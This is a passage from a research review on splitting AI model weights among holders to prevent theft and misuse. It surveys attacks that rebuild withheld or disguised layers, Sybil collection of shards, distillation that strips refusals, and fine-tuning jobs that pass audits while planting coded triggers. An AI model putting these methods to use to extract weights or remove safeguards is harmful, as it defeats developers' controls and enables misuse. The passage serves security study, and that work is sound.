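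Someone who lacks a few layers might also leave them out and accept a weaker model. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) removed layers from four small language models and tested six abilities. Without two of its 16 layers, Llama-3.2-1B could no longer call software tools and kept only 7 percent of its mathematics score. After brief retraining, the six abilities averaged 83 percent of their original level. The study's main retraining runs used 1 million to 4.5 million tokens, and most of those for this model ran on a laptop's graphics processor.

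Several conditions made this easier than it would be for a holder of a split model. Dhoka and colleagues removed the layers that seemed to matter least, whereas a careful developer would withhold the ones that matter most. The complete model generated the retraining examples, although a holder with access to the shared service could obtain such examples too. When the researchers removed four of the 16 layers, five of the six abilities fell to chance, and they removed fewer for the main study, whereas each holder in an even three-way split lacks about two thirds of the layers.

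Refusing harmful requests was one of the six abilities, and removing layers damaged it in all four models. The retraining data included examples of refusals to restore it. Someone who wants a model without safeguards could leave those examples out.

The best layers for a developer to withhold may depend on how an attacker would replace them. In *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026) evaluated about 53,000 versions of language models with different groups of layers removed. They left some versions unrepaired and replaced the missing layers in others with a simple linear formula, without retraining. The layers that the models could best spare were scattered without repair but formed one continuous block with it. A shard is usually one continuous block, so a developer who tested the damage without considering repair could overestimate the protection. However,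 the researchers had the intact models, which a holder of one shard does not.

### Judging the attacker's cost

All the hardness figures are upper bounds. If Bob can complete the model with 40 percent of the original training compute using a known method, the true hardness is 40 percent or less. Martic and colleagues tried at most four retraining methods, and only two on the image classifiers. They thought much faster ones probably exist. Alice needs a lower bound on the compute that any method would take, and experiments can't provide one. The 2018 tests also didn't give Bob everything a real holder might have, such as recordings of the activations that Alice sent him in the past. Martic and colleagues suggested designing networks to be hard to complete, but a designer can only test them against known methods.

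The best argument for splitting by layers is that an attack can be expensive even when the hardness is low. For a model that cost $300 million to train, a hardness of 40 percent means $120 million, and 2 percent still means $6 million. Someone with the full weights can remove the safety fine-tuning for tens of dollars. If percentages like these hold for large language models, which no published test has established, splitting a model this expensive would stop nearly everyone except governments and large companies. The figure of 60 percent or more from Long and colleagues is for a language model with about a billion weights and a design that also keeps changing the shards. If a model cost only $100,000 to train, a small company could afford even 40 percent of that.

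An attacker may not need full recovery either. ResNet50 without its first layer regained the 90 percent level with about 2 percent of the training originally needed to reach it. A language model at the 90 percent level might be much less useful than that sounds, since it learns grammar and common phrases early and difficult skills late. But the abilities don't all return together. The copy of Llama2-70B with a replaced last layer kept 97 percent of its score on exam questions but only 59 percent in programming. Such a copy might be of little use for writing malicious software and still answer most questions about chemistry.

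## The case for shards that keep changing

Ben needs to rebuild missing layers only if he can't get copies of them. If Ada, Ben and Cleo are the only holders, he would have to steal the other shards or persuade someone to hand them over. In a network that anyone can join, he could instead keep rejoining under new names until he had run every part of the model. A copied shard stays usable until the model changes, so he could collect the pieces over weeks and join them without retraining.

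Long and colleagues designed Unextractable Protocol Models (UPMs) to prevent this, and presented the method at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. The participants keep altering their shards in matching ways, so that the model works as before but shards copied at different times don't fit together.

### Making a shared model pay

The method comes from Pluralis Research, a company that Alexander Long started in 2023 to train large language models on computers belonging to many people. The method is meant to let those people earn money from the models they help train. In *A Third Path*, Long (2025) argues that volunteers will never supply enough computing power for a leading model, so contributors need a share of the revenue. Anyone with a full copy of the model could undercut them by running it more cheaply in a data centre.

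Protection against misuse is a by-product. Long (2024), in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, says that when nobody can take the weights away, any change to the model has to go through the group's decision-making. He expects this to reduce malicious fine-tuning, although it also makes a dangerous model harder to inspect or shut down. The UPM experiments measure how hard it is to obtain a model that predicts text well. None of them involves safety training, so they don't test the claim about fine-tuning.

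The secrecy covers only the weights. The code, the training data and the architecture can all be public.

### One participant under many names

In a UPM network, each computer runs one block of consecutive layers and exchanges activations and gradients with the computers that run the neighbouring blocks. Several computers run copies of the same block, which lets more people take part and keeps the model working when someone disconnects. The network assigns newcomers to blocks at random, without revealing which block they have.

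In a Sybil attack, one actor poses as many participants. The network could limit each participant to one block, but that would restrain only people who use a single identity. Long and colleagues rejected central identity checks and cryptographic protection because they would restrict the network or slow it down too much.

Frequent departures wouldn't look suspicious. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a public run in which Pluralis Research and outside contributors trained a model with 8.6 billion weights over the internet. In 40 days, 330 contributor machines took part, with 669 arrivals and 607 departures.

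### How the blocks change

Suppose, for example, that the last weight in Ada's block is 6 and the first weight in Ben's is 5. An input of 1 comes out of Ada's block as 6 and out of Ben's as 30. Ada's computer picks a random number, say 2, and sends it to Ben's. Ada's computer multiplies its weight by 2 and Ben's divides its weight by 2. The weights are now 12 and 2.5, and an input of 1 still comes out as 30. Both computers then delete the 2. At the next change, Ada's computer picks 4, the weights become 48 and 0.625, and the output is again 30.

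A thief who copied Ada's weight before the first change and Ben's after the second has 6 and 0.625, which together turn 1 into 3.75 instead of 30. To correct for this, he needs the product of the two random numbers, 8. He knows the 4, because he was running Ben's block when it arrived, but he doesn't know the 2. If only one change had separated his copies, he would have known the only random number he needed. This is why newcomers must wait for two changes before they get a block.

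A real boundary carries many activations, 2,048 per token in Llama-3.2-1B. Instead of a single number, Ada's computer picks a random matrix, a table of about 4.2 million numbers that mixes the activations together. Ben's block absorbs the inverse matrix, which undoes the mixing, so the random matrix must be invertible. Guessing the missing matrix is infeasible at this size.

The method is stronger on transformers because their skip connections carry each block's input through to its output. The input arrives mixed by one random matrix and the output has to leave mixed by another, so some of the weights in every block depend on the matrices at both of its boundaries. A thief therefore needs copies of all the blocks from almost the same moment, and can't match them pair by pair using copies from different times. By contrast, skip connections seemed to make ResNet50 easier to repair in the 2018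 experiments.

Most of the experiments use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a list of numbers without stretching it. Stretching would magnify rounding errors, and the errors would grow exponentially with repeated changes. A computer can also draw orthogonal matrices so that each one is equally likely, which leaves no pattern for an attacker to exploit.

### The chance of collecting a matching set

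Long and colleagues calculate how likely an attacker is to collect every block. Without the changes, the probability is approximately:

(pRT)<sup>S</sup>

Here p is the fraction of the network's computers that the attacker controls, R is the number of copies of each block, T is the number of periods the attacker spends in the network, and S is the number of blocks. A period is the time between two changes, which is 30 seconds in the paper's main example. On average, the attacker runs pR copies of each block at any one time.

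With the changes, the attacker has to get all the blocks within three consecutive periods, because he can convert weights only from one period to the next and so can bring all three to the middle one. The probability falls to approximately:

(T − 2)(3pR)<sup>S</sup>

The main gain from changing the shards is that T, the attacker's time, is no longer raised to a power. In a model with 20 blocks, doubling T only doubles the attacker's chance of success, whereas with fixed shards it multiplies that chance by about a million.

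Both formulas are approximations that work only for small probabilities. Long and colleagues suggest keeping 3pR below about 0.2. The exact expression comes from asking how an attacker could fail. He misses one copy of a block in one period with probability 1 − p, and he misses all R copies in three periods with probability (1 − p)<sup>3R</sup>. His chance of getting every block in those three periods is therefore:

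(1 − (1 − p)<sup>3R</sup>)<sup>S</sup>

For a network with 20 blocks and 10 copies of each, the expression gives these results. The last column assumes the shards change every 30 seconds, or about a million periods a year.

| Attacker's share of computers | Chance in any three periods | Chance within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 2.6 × 10<sup>−31</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>−25</sup> |
| 1 percent | 2 × 10<sup>−12</sup> | 1 in 470,000 |
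| 2 percent | 1.4 × 10<sup>−7</sup> | 14 percent |
| 3 percent | 3.5 × 10<sup>−5</sup> | nearly certain |
| 10 percent | 42 percent | nearly certain |

An attacker with 0.1 percent of the computers will never succeed by luck if the shards keep changing. If the shards stayed the same, that attacker would have a 99.9 percent chance of collecting every block within 1,000 periods, or a little over eight hours.

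It makes almost no difference against an attacker with 10 percent of the computers, who runs an average of one copy of every block at any time. Long and colleagues state that they assume an honest majority, but the table shows that this attacker wins within minutes even though honest people own the other 90 percent. The model's safety depends on their other assumption, that any attacker or group of attackers controls only a tiny part of the network.

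These figures are pessimistic in treating every period as a fresh random draw, as if the network constantly moved everyone to new blocks. Long and colleagues instead recommend leaving each computer where it is and giving free places to whoever has waited longest. If nobody moved, the attacker with 10 percent would get only one draw, with about a 1 in 5,300 chance of covering all 20 blocks. How often he could try again would depend on how quickly he could leave and return, and the paper doesn't calculate this.

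An attacker's share of the pool can also be small only if the pool is large. This example has 200 places, and in a pool of only 200 computers, one computer would be 0.5 percent. An attacker needs at least one computer, so a share of 0.1 percent is possible only if at least 1,000 computers are running or waiting to join.

The attacker's chance of success also depends on the type of model. In a network without skip connections, an attacker can match the blocks pair by pair, and the probability is approximately ((T − 2)(3pR)<sup>2</sup>)<sup>S−1</sup>. With 20 blocks and 10 copies, the exact formula gives an attacker who controls 0.1 percent of the computers a 20 percent chance within a day and near certainty within a week.

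### Whether the model survives the changes

Changing the shards repeatedly is useful only if the model keeps working well. Long and colleagues applied 10,000 changes to two small language models, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, and perplexity moved by less than 0.01 when weights were stored as 32-bit numbers. At one change every 30 seconds, 10,000 changes would take about three and a half days. Each change adds little work, so the average delay is about 3 percent.

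Companies usually run models with 16-bit numbers to save memory, but at that precision the rounding errors added up until the models became unusable. The researchers kept this drift negligible by storing a more precise copy of each block on disk, changing that copy, and reloading the working version from it.

Training corrects small errors by itself, but the optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into corrections, usually keeps a record of earlier gradients that has to change along with the weights. AdamW, a very common optimizer, stores squared gradients, and this record can't be converted after a change because squaring removes the plus and minus signs. Long and colleagues avoided the problem by using a newer optimizer called Muon. They trained three sizes of GPT-2, an older language model, on 1.9 billion tokens, with a change every half million tokens. With orthogonal matrices,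 each model's final error was within 0.01 of its error in normal training.

They also tried matrices that stretch the activations, which should be harder for an attacker to undo. Very slight stretching was harmless, but somewhat more stretching raised the largest model's error from 3.16 to 4.48, and strong stretching made training fail. The scrambling therefore can't be made much harsher without harming the model.

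### The cost of repairing mismatched blocks

An attacker who has collected every block at different times could try to repair the mismatches by retraining. Long and colleagues measure the difficulty with an excludability ratio, which is the computing needed to obtain an equivalent model divided by the computing used to train the original. The ratio resembles the hardness that Martic and colleagues measured, but it also counts the computing the attacker uses to take part in the network. A ratio of 1 means that the stolen blocks save the attacker no computing, and a ratio near 0 means that the attacker needs very little compared with the original training.

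The researchers tested this on Llama-3.2-1B. They treated each layer as a separate block, mismatched the boundaries between layers and joined the pieces. The resulting model had a perplexity above 60,000, about as bad as a model with random weights. They then retrained it on FineWeb, a large collection of web text, and compared how much training it needed with how much a new model needed on the same text. They did this for the weights that Meta released and for a version they had trained themselves.

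Reaching a perplexity of 20, slightly worse than Meta's original model, took at least 60 percent of the tokens needed to train from scratch. Reaching 17 took about 80 percent. The stolen pieces therefore reduced the training the attacker needed, but by less when the attacker aimed for a better model. ResNet50 showed the opposite pattern in 2018, when regaining most of its performance took very little compute.

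The experiment can't establish the paper's claim that the ratio doesn't fall below 0.6. By definition, the ratio depends on the best possible attack, but the experiment tested only ordinary retraining with a well-chosen learning rate. A better method would lower the figure. The experiment also used a model cut into as many blocks as it has layers. An appendix reports that models with only a few mismatched boundaries responded best to gentler retraining, close to normal fine-tuning, but the paper doesn't give the ratio for them. The run that Avraham and colleagues describe had seven blocks and therefore six boundaries. The ratio for repairing six mismatches might be much lower than 0.6.

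Perplexity is also only a rough guide to what an attacker would gain, because it doesn't show which knowledge or skills came back. The paper doesn't test those separately.

Pluralis Research originally wanted more protection than the tests found. According to its *Protocol Learning, Protocol Models and the Great Convergence*, no group of participants should be able to extract a usable model with less computing than it took to train, which means a ratio of at least 1. Long and colleagues now argue that even a ratio slightly above 0.1 would probably make a large model too expensive for any individual or group of attackers to extract. At 0.1, extracting a model that cost $300 million to train would still cost $30 million.

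### Matching the blocks directly

The attacker would not need to retrain if he could calculate the missing matrices. Long and colleagues found that he can do this, but only if the same activations reached the boundary at both times when he copied the blocks on either side. He could then compare the two scrambled versions. The excludability ratio would drop almost to zero, because the calculation takes very little compute compared with training.

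They consider the condition unrealistic. A large network handles a huge variety of text and sends each piece to randomly chosen computers, so the same input is very unlikely to reach the attacker at both times. A participant who tried to force a match would have to send false activations, which would differ from those that other copies of the same block produce. The network could detect this and expel him before he finished. Training itself also keeps changing the weights, which makes old copies harder to match, but a finished model doesn't have this extra protection.

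The argument depends on reliable checking, which the UPM paper assumes but doesn't provide. *SENTINEL* (2026) makes progress on this by monitoring running averages of the activations and gradients that pass between blocks and looking for unusual values. Its F1 scores, which combine the share of attackers caught with the share of alarms that are correct, were above 90 percent in simulated attacks on training. But it is designed to stop sabotage, and an attacker who wants to copy the model has reason to disturb the training as little as possible.

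### From simulation to a working network

Long and colleagues ran all their experiments on single machines, with models of at most about 1.5 billion weights. They didn't test the method over a real network, and they left out side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from clues such as how long a computation takes. Nobody outside Pluralis Research appears to have published a test of it.

The company's own public runs don't fill the gap. Avraham and colleagues mention UPMs as an extension of their approach, but they trained the 8.6-billion-weight model with AdamW, so the method as published wouldn't have worked in that run. Pluralis Research's *What is Agora?* lists the four papers the system is based on, and the UPM paper isn't one of them. The same page mentions a later run, in September 2026, of a 13-billion-weight model. Pluralis Research's *Overview* of the system describes defence against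 hostile participants as future work.

The 8.6-billion-weight run also differed from the open network in the UPM paper. Avraham and colleagues write that the run "was not decentralized". A central service assigned newcomers to whichever block was short of computers, not at random. Contributors could run only the five middle blocks, while Pluralis Research ran the first and the last. The results of Huang and colleagues suggest that keeping outsiders away from the layers at the start of a model may be valuable protection.

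Pluralis Research could have assembled the whole model, because its machines averaged the weights within each block and regularly saved copies for newcomers to download. At one point, the company's public dashboard for the run attributed 92 percent of the computing power to the company and 8 percent to contributors. UPMs were not in use, and an operator with that large a share would have far exceeded what they can handle. They could restrain the operator as well as the contributors only if nobody, including the founder, supplied more than a percent or two of the computers.

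Such a network would also have to train an expensive model for a ratio of 0.6 to deter anyone. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* concludes that training over the internet still lags far behind training in data centres. An attacker could instead start from one of the stronger models whose weights are already public.

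## The case against: attacks that rebuild hidden or disguised weights

For both fixed and changing shards, the evidence of security is that the attacks tried so far required a lot of resources. Sceptics answer that this kind of evidence has a poor record. In a neighbouring field, designers who hide weights on machines they don't control have often tested a new method against the attacks they knew about and published it as secure, only for other researchers to break it.

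### Disguised weights on an untrusted processor

A company may want to let customers run its model on their own machines, so that their data stays there, but prevent them from copying the model. It could put the whole model in a TEE, but the TEEs in ordinary processors have little memory and are much slower than graphics processors. Most graphics processors have no TEE, so customers can read everything on them. SOLID hides a few complete layers and leaves the rest readable. Many other designs give customers every layer in disguised form.

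In these designs, the graphics processor does most of the computation by multiplying the activations by the disguised weights. The TEE corrects the results and performs the lighter steps, such as softmax and layer normalisation. Zhou, Luo and colleagues describe an early version called Slalom, which disguised the data passing through the model, not the weights. It added random numbers to the data before sending it to the graphics processor, then subtracted their effect from the result.

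Suppose Ben owns the machine and one small layer turns two inputs into two outputs. The first output uses the weights 3 and 4, and the second uses 5 and 1. For the inputs 1 and 2, the correct outputs are 3 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 11 and 5 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 7. The TEE doubles the first pair of weights to get 6 and 8, multiplies the second pair by 10 to get 50 and 10, and swaps the order of the pairs. Ben's graphics processor then computes 70 and 22. The TEE divides 70 by 10 and 22 by 2, then swaps the results back to get 11 and 7.

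In a real layer, each output depends on a column of hundreds or thousands of weights. The TEE multiplies the whole column by the same secret number, so it needs only one division to correct the output. This makes the design fast, but it also preserves the ratios between the weights in the column. Ben sees 6 and 8 instead of 3 and 4, but the ratio is the same.

A thorough disguise would add a different random number to every weight, as secret sharing does. But to correct the results, the TEE would have to multiply the activations by all those random numbers itself, which is as much work as running the layer. Zhou, Li and colleagues call this "self-defeating" in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026). Designers therefore use far fewer secrets than there are weights. A typical layer of BERT has 768 columns of 768 weights, or about 590,000 weights,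 but reordering and rescaling the columns takes only 1,536 secret numbers.

### One weakness in several disguises

*Game of Arrows* (Wang et al., 2025) showed that five widely used disguises preserve these ratios and that an attacker can exploit them. It proposed a replacement, ArrowCloak, which changes the ratios by adding some multiple of one secret column to every column. The paper argued that undoing this would be as hard as solving Learning with Errors, a mathematical problem on which much modern cryptography relies, but two groups had broken ArrowCloak by September 2026.

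In *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) first addressed Wang and colleagues' security argument. To base a disguise's security on a hard problem, a designer has to show that anyone who can undo the disguise could also solve that problem. Wang and colleagues had shown only that an equation describing their disguise resembled one from Learning with Errors.

Liu and colleagues then built an attack that assumes the company fine-tuned a public model and the attacker has both that model and the disguised weights. The attacker doesn't need training data or queries to the protected model. For three small models that classify text or images, the rebuilt copies gave the same answer as the originals on 94 to 99.5 percent of test inputs. A more complicated disguise, with 512 secret columns instead of one, reduced agreement on a two-way sentiment task to 48 percent,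 which is no better than guessing. But it required more computation in the TEE, and the attack still recovered almost all of the hidden column order.

Zhou, Li and colleagues found that seven published schemes disguise the weights with only four operations: reordering columns, rescaling them, changing a small fraction of individual weights, and adding a mask built from a few secret columns. Much of the information about the ratios within each column survives any combination of these operations. They tested their attack, Collapse, on the disguises from five schemes (NNSplitter, LoRO, TSQP, TransLinkGuard and ArrowCloak) and on a combination of all four operations.

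The attacker in these tests controlled the machine, knew the public base model and could record differently disguised copies of the same weights. The attacker could query the protected model to label a set of examples no larger than 1 percent of the original training data. The "black-box" baseline was an attacker with the same base model and examples but no disguised weights. On average, the baseline reached 62.5 percent accuracy, Collapse about 90 percent, and an attacker with full access to the weights 91.1 percent.

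The disguises had seemed safe because attackers who used the disguised weights without undoing the disguise reached only about 40 percent accuracy, which is worse than they would have done without the weights.

Several schemes change the disguise every few rounds to stop an attacker from building up observations. Zhou, Li and colleagues found that this can backfire, because comparing several disguised versions of the same weights can reveal more than a single version does.

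The four models in the Collapse tests had between 86 million and 1.5 billion weights, and all the tasks were classification. Both attacks also need the public model that the company started from, which limits what they imply for safety fine-tuning. Someone who has that model can already remove its safeguards, so the attacker gains only the company's private improvements. If a leading developer's model was never public in any form, attackers have no public version to start from.

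### Reused random numbers

*Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) broke a disguise without using a public base model. In some systems, the TEE adds random noise to the activations before they go to the graphics processor. Calculating the effect of fresh noise every time is slow, so a system may instead prepare a small set of noise patterns in advance, such as 10, and mix them in new proportions for each request. Because every mixture comes from the same 10 patterns, this breaks the rule against reusing random numbers that also protects multiplication on secret shares.

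The researchers tested a version of TransLinkGuard that takes this shortcut. Their attacker knew the design and could watch and alter everything that passed between the TEE and the graphics processor, but couldn't see inside the TEE. For Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion weights, recovering the secrets of one layer took 14,346 queries and about six minutes of computing. For a model with 405 billion weights, one layer took about 101 minutes. At those rates, a single processor thread would need just over three hours for the smaller model's 32 layers and about nine days for the larger model's 126.

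The rebuilt Llama model scored exactly the same as the original on maths problems. It also ran 13 times faster than the protected version because it no longer needed the TEE. With a copy like this, an attacker could remove the safety fine-tuning as cheaply as from any open-weight model. Preparing more noise patterns didn't help, because the attack time grew only in proportion to their number.

Saini and colleagues also defeated the tamper checks in two other systems, Soter and TSQP, so the machine's owner could alter the outsourced calculations undetected.

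### Stronger disguises and stronger hardware

Zhou, Li and colleagues propose a new disguise that mixes columns with one another and rows with one another, so that the original ratios are not preserved. The table gives the attacker's accuracy, in percent, on one task for each model.

| Model and task | No weights | Attack on ArrowCloak | Attack on the new disguise | Full access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
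| ViT-Base, images | 68.4 | 89.8 | 53.4 | 90.4 |
| BERT-Base, sentiment | 58.2 | 92.6 | 60.0 | 93.2 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, sentiment | 51.2 | 94.1 | 66.9 | 94.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, sentiment | 69.5 | 96.1 | 64.0 | 96.7 |

On average across the nine tests of the new disguise, the attacker did no better with the disguised weights than without them, although the weights still helped with Qwen2.5-0.5B. The researchers reused the earlier attack without adapting it to the new disguise, and they don't claim universal security. ArrowCloak had passed a similar test in 2025, when it withstood the attack it was designed to stop.

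A scheme with a sound proof could end this cycle. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called MOSAIC that hides both the model and the user's data from untrusted graphics processors. Its security depends on the difficulty of Learning with Errors and one other standard problem. In a test on a model with 72 billion weights, the trusted part of the system took 43 milliseconds per token. But MOSAIC doesn't check the results that come back, so a malicious party could alter them. It is also designed for data centres, where the trusted part can itself be a powerful graphics processor. *SLIM*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, still describes the existing schemes for customers' own devices as either secure but slow or fast but insecure, and it proposes yet another way of mixing the weights.

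Some recent server hardware makes disguises unnecessary. NVIDIA's Hopper graphics processors have their own TEE and can run a whole language model inside it, with a slowdown of less than 7 percent for most requests, according to Zhou, Luo and colleagues. The weights are then only as safe as the hardware. The attacks on disguises all assumed a perfect TEE, but other researchers have extracted weights by causing hardware faults or observing memory traffic. Because the processor holds all of the model's weights, a successful break-in could expose them all at once.

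### TaylorMLP and the call for definitions

TaylorMLP, published in 2024, doesn't need a TEE. The developer gives users an altered version of the weights that runs on ordinary hardware, but up to eight times more slowly than the original. The altered version replaces the weights in the feed-forward layers, which hold a large share of a transformer's weights, with the coefficients of Taylor series, formulas that approximate a curve by adding up powers. The paper claimed that this would protect the developer's ownership and that users couldn't feasibly fine-tune the result.

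*Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* describes an attack that needed only the released weights. On six models with 125 million to 13 billion weights, it recovered between 99.76 and 100 percent of the altered weights to within 1 percent of their true values. For the largest model, Llama-2-13B, the attack took less than ten minutes on a computer without a graphics processor, at an estimated cost of 22 cents. It worked because the release contained several numbers derived from each original weight, which together were enough to recover it. A developer can't recall weights that people have already downloaded, so a release scheme has to withstand every attack discovered later.

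The same paper traces the failure to vague security claims and proposes formal definitions, framed as games against an adversary. In the simplest game, the adversary wins by recovering the original weights. In another, he wins by getting the altered model's answers with less computation than the scheme is supposed to require. In a third, he receives the altered weights and two possible originals, and wins by identifying which original they came from. A scheme passes a game only if no adversary with limited computing power can do noticeably better than chance.

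The paper also calls for designers to prove their claims from well-studied assumptions and to have people attack the finished system, which may differ from the one in the proof. These demands are sensible, but none of the three games covers fine-tuning, so a scheme could pass all three games and still let users train the safeguards out of the altered version.

These failures are only indirect evidence about withheld layers, because a disguised layer still contains its weights in some form, while withholding a layer leaves only its effects on the rest of the model. UPMs are more like the broken schemes, since mismatched shards still contain all the weights in scrambled form. UPMs scramble the weights far more thoroughly than reordering or rescaling does, but none of these attacks targeted UPMs, so the results don't show whether that is enough to prevent recovery.

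### Copying a model from its answers

Distillation works even against perfect secret sharing, because the attacker needs only the model's answers. He can start with an open-weight model that already writes well and train it on those answers. The test of SOLID with every layer hidden made this kind of copying look harder than it is, because the attacker started from random weights.

Jahan and Sun (2025), in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, tested whether a copy inherits the original's safeguards. They sent 48,000 ordinary medical questions to Meditron-7B, a medical language model, and trained Llama 3 8B on 25,000 of the answers. This cost about $12. The copy answered such questions much as Meditron did, but it gave unsafe answers to 86 percent of the harmful requests in their test, compared with 66 percent for Meditron and 46 percent for Llama 3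 before the training.

The training examples contained no refusals for the copy to learn, and the training weakened the refusals that Llama 3 already had. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports the same kind of loss in several model families after distillation on harmless tasks. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports that training student models on a teacher's safe answers, which was meant to make them safer, made them less safe. The paper suggests that the students may have magnified small flaws in the teacher, OpenAI's o1-mini, whose safeguards failed against 3.1 percent of jailbreak attempts.

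Jahan and Sun's experiment is weaker evidence that distillation transfers ability. Llama 3 8B is newer and slightly larger than Meditron-7B, so the copy didn't have to catch up with a much stronger model. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) found that open models trained on a safeguarded leading model's harmless answers closed about 40 percent of the gap with an unrestricted leading model in one hazardous domain. Splitting the leading model's weights wouldn't have prevented this, though it could still have protected the capabilities that the open models didn't gain.

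### Defences against distillation

Many recent models write out long reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning is valuable for training a copy. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google therefore show users only a summary of it. Another defence, antidistillation sampling, changes the model's text to make it less useful for training.

Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues found in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that both defences can fail if the attacker keeps training the copy with reinforcement learning. In their version, the model tries many answers to questions with checkable solutions, and training reinforces whatever led to correct answers. Earlier studies had tested defences immediately after distillation, before any such training.

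A student with half a billion weights did worse at maths after learning from text altered by antidistillation sampling than after learning from normal text. Reinforcement learning then almost eliminated the difference, even when the alteration was strong enough to reduce the teacher's performance by 30 percent. A much stronger alteration did lasting damage to the student, but it cut the teacher's performance by 86 percent, which would ruin the service for everyone.

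Summarizing the reasoning gave little protection either. The researchers trained small models using summaries and answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6. For the Claude and GPT models, they could compare these students with ones trained on the full reasoning, and the two groups performed about equally well after reinforcement learning. Their explanation is that distillation widens the range of problems a student can solve occasionally and reinforcement learning makes it solve them reliably, so the examples don't have to be perfect.

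All of these experiments were about maths, and no student model trained in both ways had more than 3 billion weights. But distillation is already happening on a much larger scale. Javaheri and colleagues cite a September 2026 advisory in which US security agencies accuse Chinese AI companies of "industrial-scale distillation campaigns" against American ones.

They see more promise in examining many requests together, because a single request for a mathematical proof looks the same whether it comes from a researcher or from someone trying to copy the model. Attackers make this harder by spreading their requests over many accounts. Refusing all questions on a subject can also work. Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, had safeguards against answering cybersecurity questions, and these reportedly defeated a rival company's attempt to copy its skills in that field.

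The holders of a split model could use either defence unless their protocol hides the requests from them. Even then, they could limit how many requests each user makes, but Jahan and Sun needed only 25,000 answers to train their copy.

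## Whether safeguards can be removed without obtaining the whole model

Stealing, rebuilding or distilling a model gives someone a copy to run in private, but safeguards can sometimes be removed without one. The holders of a split model may agree to a training job that removes the safeguards, or one holder may retrain the layers it already has. Users can also get harmful answers from an unchanged model. Most splitting designs are meant only to stop any party from copying the model, so all of this remains possible unless the holders add other checks.

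Even with additive sharing, one party can change a weight without knowing its old or new value. Ada, Ben and Cleo's shares of the weight 7 were 52, 81 and 74. If Ben changes his share to 86, the total becomes 212 and the weight becomes 12. Using blind changes like this to remove the model's refusals would be much harder, and nobody appears to have published a demonstration.

### Training jobs that the holders approve

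A veto over training protects the safeguards only if the holders can tell harmful training jobs from harmless ones. Commercial fine-tuning services are the nearest real test, because the company keeps the weights and decides whether to run each customer's job. Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI warned in a policy brief (Stanford HAI, 2024) that closed models with such a service were much closer in risk to open models than to fully closed ones.

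Companies have since added checks. Microsoft screens a customer's training data for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm before fine-tuning, and tests the finished model in simulated conversations before the customer can use it, according to its *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*. OpenAI tests fine-tuned models in 13 categories and blocks any model that fails too many tests in one category, according to its *Supervised fine-tuning*. These measures have had some effect. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) found that early published attacks no longer worked, but every fine-tunable model it tested was still vulnerable to newer ones.

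*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) describes eight harmful versions of OpenAI's models made through the company's own fine-tuning service. The training data passed the screening because each example looked harmless by itself. All eight models also passed the company's other checks, and some gave harmful answers only when a user wrote in a certain code or included a certain phrase. A better filter may not prevent this. *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025) describes harmful fine-tuning jobs built entirely from harmless examples, and concludes that no defence can be reliable if it checks examples one at a time.

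Those companies could at least read the training data. The holders of a split model may not be able to, since MPC hides the data by design. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) explains that splitting by layers can hide it too, because the raw text and the correct answers can stay with the data's owner. *Client-Cooperative Split Learning* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) goes further with a system for training classifiers in which the data's owner adds noise to the activations and replaces the real labels with coded ones, so that the people training the layers can't work out the task. A hospital might want this for its patients' records, but it leaves the holders unable to judge what they are helping to train.

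Inspecting the resulting weight changes may not help much in detecting harmful training. *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (2024) studied a different arrangement, in which many contributors train on private data and a coordinator combines their results. The coordinator could hardly distinguish contributors who had trained on harmful examples from the others. The paper proposed that the coordinator do its own safety training at the end. All the experiments used Llama 2.

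OpenAI is closing its self-service fine-tuning platform. According to its published schedule, new customers lost access in May 2026, and active customers can't start new jobs from January 6, 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. OpenAI gives no safety reason for the closure. The holders of a split model could also refuse all outside training jobs, which would be safer than approving jobs they can't inspect. They would still have to judge each other's proposals for updating the model.

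### Retraining only some of the layers

Anyone who holds a model's layers in readable form can change them without approval. SOLID hides a model's first few layers in a TEE and lets customers fine-tune the rest. Huang and colleagues tested this fine-tuning on programming, maths, medicine, finance, law and alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend). Layers that can learn better behaviour can probably also learn worse behaviour. This is an inference, because SOLID's security tests measured only how well an attacker could copy the model. Huang and colleagues' argument that keeping a model closed reduces misuse relies on restricting access to authorised users, not on stopping those users from changing the model.

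Nobody appears to have published a test of whether customers can remove a model's refusals when some of its layers are hidden from them. The closest evidence is *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), in which Lee, Lee and colleagues retrained models on harmful examples with some layers frozen, so that training couldn't change them.

To choose which layers to freeze, they first removed a model's refusals in the ordinary way. They then ran the modified model alongside the original and replaced its activations at one layer with the original's. The refusals returned when this layer was deep enough, which suggested that protecting the layers up to that depth might protect the refusals. In Llama-3.1-8B, they therefore froze 18 of the 32 layers.

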